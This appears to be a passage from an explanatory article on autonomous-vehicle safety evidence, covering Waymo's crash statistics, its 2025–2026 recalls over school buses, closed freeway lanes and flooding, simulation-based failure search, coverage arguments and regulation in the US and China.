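The comparison with human drivers depends on some adjustments. Waymo raises the human rate because people don't report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The company also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed was also 82 per cent lower.

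There is still little data on serious injuries in the newest area, Atlanta. The fleet had none there, but at the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, it would have had a 15 per cent chance of having none. In Austin, that chance was only 3 per cent. Waymo does not yet report a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles.

The record also covers only surface streets, and none of the five areas has much snow. The overall reduction also depends on the local mix of crashes. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than human drivers, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. A city where rear-end crashes are more common could therefore show a smaller reduction even if the cars drove just as well there.

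### What a pooled rate can hide

A newly opened city may contribute so few miles that a failed transfer hardly changes the total. Suppose one city supplies 1 million of 270 million miles and has five times the usual crash rate. Relative to the usual rate, the pooled rate is

$$\frac{269\times1+1\times5}{270}=\frac{274}{270}\approx1.015,$$

an increase of only 1.5 per cent. With Waymo's figures, the pooled injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles, and the reported reduction would still round to 82 per cent. The new city's own rate would be 3.35, well above the human rate in Phoenix.

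Separate figures for the city would help, but a million miles is not much evidence. At the usual rate, the chance of three or more injury crashes in that distance is only 3 per cent, so three crashes would be a reasonable trigger for an investigation. But if the rate were five times higher, there would still be a 35 per cent chance of fewer than three crashes.

An IIHS study shows how much results can differ between cities. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and included only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent. Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate by 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin. Waymo had only begun limited service in Austin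 in 2024, and the sample was small. The company's later figures for Austin are much better, but they cover only injury crashes.

Pooling can also hide a bad software release. Waymo combines all releases because smaller groups would give less precise results. The combined rate describes the fleet's history and may differ from the rate for the current release.

### Reusing earlier searches for failures

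Instead of waiting for crashes, engineers can search for them in simulation. An algorithm controls the disturbances around the car, such as a pedestrian's movements, and tries to cause a collision. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, studied how to reuse these searches when the car's software changes. They reward the algorithm at each step with

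$$R(s,x,s')=\lambda\log p(x\mid s)+\mathbf 1\{s'\in E\},$$

where $x$ is the disturbance, $p(x\mid s)$ is its natural probability, $E$ is the set of failures and $\lambda$ is a small positive weight. The second term rewards a failure. The first makes the algorithm prefer a failure that needs only a few unusual movements to one that needs many.

Each search produces a network that estimates the value of every disturbance in every state. For a new system, the method combines the old networks $Q_i$ with one that learns from scratch:

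$$Q(s)=w_0(s)\,Q_{\text{new}}(s)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i(s)\,Q_i(s).$$

The weights depend on the state, so the search can use an old solution in one situation and ignore it in another. A second version also learns to transform the inputs and outputs of the old networks. For example, this may let the search adapt an attack on the old car's blind spot to a new car whose blind spot points in a different direction.

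Corso and Kochenderfer tested this on a simulated car with a blind spot at a pedestrian crossing. In one series, the blind spot shrank from 30 to 6 degrees over ten versions of the car. Reusing earlier searches sometimes matched the results of a search from scratch with less than a tenth of the training. The transformations helped most when the systems had different weaknesses. Retraining only the last layer of the previous network started well but usually ended with worse results than starting from scratch.

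These savings apply to a changed car in a similar environment. The method keeps the states, the disturbances and their probabilities fixed, and a move to another city can change all three. If the old search could only move pedestrians, it cannot find a crash with a scooter riding against the traffic. Different local habits can also make a previously unlikely failure common, even if the types of disturbance stay the same.

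Reuse may also favour variations on known failures. The network that learns from scratch reduces this risk, but the reward still favours the most likely failure over a wide variety. Corso and Kochenderfer measured how well and how quickly the searches found failures, but left which types they found to future work. Old tests are therefore good for checking whether known faults have returned, but engineers also need new searches with disturbances drawn from the target setting.

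### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's most serious recent difficulties arose on freeways, which its injury statistics leave out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 in which its cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

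The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway service in its other markets. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the construction zones. At the end of November it still had no final remedy.

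Companies do not publish their driving policies as POMDPs, so linking these failures to parts of the model requires interpretation. The filing gives two causes for the May incidents. The first, a failure to recognise the construction zone, suggests a problem with the observation model, or with a prior that gave too little probability to a closed lane. The second, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, looks more like a problem with the reward, because a car could detect the cones and still choose the closed lane. The patrol cars moved in a way that ordinary traffic does not, so the transition model may have treated them as slow vehicles to overtake.

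Cones and signs had changed the setting on roads where the fleet already operated. The June update clearly did not cover every such change, but outsiders cannot tell whether it reduced the failure rate without knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly.

### School buses and other hidden information

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The Austin school district then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November about software updates (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Waymo updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November, but Austin officials pointed to at least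 three later incidents (The Washington Times, 2025).

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. By late January 2026, Austin had recorded 23 violations and Atlanta nine, according to Education Week (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

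Since the Atlanta car slowed, it had probably detected the bus. It may have wrongly inferred that the children had finished boarding, which would be an error in the belief, or its policy may have put too little value on waiting. The recall covers software released from 20 August 2025, so the policy had also changed. American schools return around that time, so the fleet met more school buses just as it received new software. This makes it hard to tell whether the update or the change in setting was responsible.

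Crash statistics are a poor way to detect that a car fails to stop for school buses, because it can pass many stopped buses before it hits a child. Engineers can instead count how often the car stops correctly. By the rule of three, about 3,000 correct stops in a row would show, with roughly 95% confidence, that the car fails at fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000.

Waymo's second recall of November 2026 involved a clearer case of partial observability. According to Claims Journal, a car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. The officer's instruction still applied while the view was blocked. A likely explanation is that the policy, or the filter behind it, did not retain the instruction for long enough. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November.

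Another weakness appeared on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The event led to a recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, of software that could let a car slow for standing water and then drive into it. Here too the car seems to have detected something, but it may have misjudged the water's depth (an error in perception) or how deep water would affect the car (an error in the transition model). According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo updated its maps and tightened its limits on driving in bad weather as an interim remedy.

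### Preparing a new city

Operators usually combine local data with supervised driving and a gradual release. The Chinese company Momenta, for example, began public trials in Munich with Uber on 18 November 2026. According to DoNews' *方向盘自己转动的下午* (2026), Momenta had been building up its European work since 2021. It collected data on German roads, then trained and tested its system on local junctions, traffic lights, cycle lanes and tram tracks. The system also had to learn local habits about who goes first and how much space to leave. In POMDP terms, this work addresses the observation and transition models.

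Passengers can now book free rides, but a driver still sits in the front seat with hands off the wheel. The article relies on the company's account and gives no crash or intervention rates, so it describes the preparation without showing whether it worked.

A supervising driver makes the tests safer but the results harder to interpret, because the driver prevents some of the crashes that engineers want to count. Suppose a driver intervenes once every 10,000 miles. If one intervention in 100 prevents a crash, the car would crash once per million miles without the driver. If one in ten does, it would crash ten times per million miles. The engineers have to reconstruct what the car would have done without the driver, which requires a model of how other road users would have reacted.

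Waymo has expanded by city and by type of road. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, before a limited start in Austin. Before the November pause, it allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that freeway tests with trained specialists will continue.

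A gradual release limits the harm from a bad transfer while the evidence is weak. If a fleet drives 100,000 miles without an injury crash, the rule of three excludes only injury-crash rates above 30 per million miles. To show a rate below the human average of 3.77, the fleet needs about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. A company that expands from ten cars to a thousand after the first 100,000 miles therefore relies mainly on its earlier tests and its experience elsewhere.

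### Does mileage cover the dangerous situations?

Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award in 2007, argues that mileage cannot show that a robotaxi is safe. In an October 2026 interview (肖, 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*), he criticised American claims of 10 to 11 billion accident-free miles in simulation. He said such figures mean little unless companies relate them to real driving and state the weather, roads and vehicle configurations.

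Sifakis's more basic objection is that mileage has no coverage criterion, a standard for showing that the tests include all the possible dangerous situations. Engineers have such criteria for conventional software but not for automated vehicles. He estimates that driving involves about 15 kinds of manoeuvre. Engineers can verify each separately, but they must also verify the combinations, which is harder. Sequences of just three manoeuvres give $15^3=3{,}375$ possibilities, without counting differences in traffic and weather.

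Waymo does not mention Sifakis on its safety page, but it makes two arguments there that bear on his objection. First, it decides whether a release is safe enough by testing it against acceptance criteria and presenting the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. It uses its crash record as a check after release, not as the basis for that decision. Second, the fleet drives millions of miles a week and regularly meets difficult situations, such as pedestrians who emerge from behind parked cars. Waymo argues that its crash rate would be higher if the fleet could not handle them.

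The second argument is strong for common dangers in the cities where the fleet already drives. An average crash rate is statistically valid even if nobody can list all the situations behind it. But the argument is much weaker for rare dangers and for new cities, where the mix of situations may differ. The safety case could fill that gap only if there are separate reasons to believe that the tests cover the new setting, which is the problem Sifakis raises.

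The Good–Turing estimate provides a partial measure of coverage. Suppose engineers sort a million recorded situations into types, and 50 of the types appear exactly once. The estimated probability that the next situation will be of an unseen type is then about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. This estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the types, and it applies only to further driving under the same conditions. It does not measure how dangerous the unseen types are.

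Sifakis has a professional interest in the alternative he favours, because he is chief scientific adviser to the AI innovation centre of CaoCao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company. Its robotaxi project starts with a single task, picking up and dropping off passengers, and divides it into parts that engineers can check separately, such as the stopping place and the passenger's path to the car. The company plans to compare simulations with road tests and use the results to support transfers between cities. Dividing a single task in this way makes coverage easier to define, but only for a small part of driving.

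### Approval for stated conditions

Regulators can limit the problem by approving a vehicle only for particular conditions. A vehicle's operational design domain is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions it is meant to drive in. A Level 4 vehicle, such as Waymo's, drives without human supervision but only within that domain.

A regulator can change these limits without withdrawing approval altogether, as California did with its freeway order. The state restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), but the cars may still use other streets. To return to the freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that it has corrected the problems, and its safety record on surface streets does not meet that condition.

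At the federal level, NHTSA responded to the incidents above with investigations and recalls after the cars were in service. Companies must report crashes to the agency, but not the miles they drive. IIHS considers this system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, because a regulator cannot calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

According to 肖, China published a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. A draft revision of the road traffic law would hold manufacturers and importers responsible for traffic violations that occur while the automated system is active. Sifakis expects China's approach of rules and compliance tests to be an advantage in the long run, even if it slows development. Robotaxis in China still operate only in limited areas and under specified conditions.

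An operational design domain does not fix the probabilities in a POMDP. "City streets in dry weather" could describe both a place where drivers usually give way and one where they rarely do. A car can therefore stay within its approved conditions while its transition model becomes badly wrong. Regulators would also need local evidence, such as crash rates for each city or, for a shield, measurements of how often drivers exceed the shield's assumed maximum speed.

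Some limits are also easier to enforce than others. An operator can keep cars off freeways by removing them from the permitted routes. A rule against entering closed lanes is much harder to enforce because the car has to recognise that the lane is closed, which Waymo's cars failed to do in some of the construction zones.
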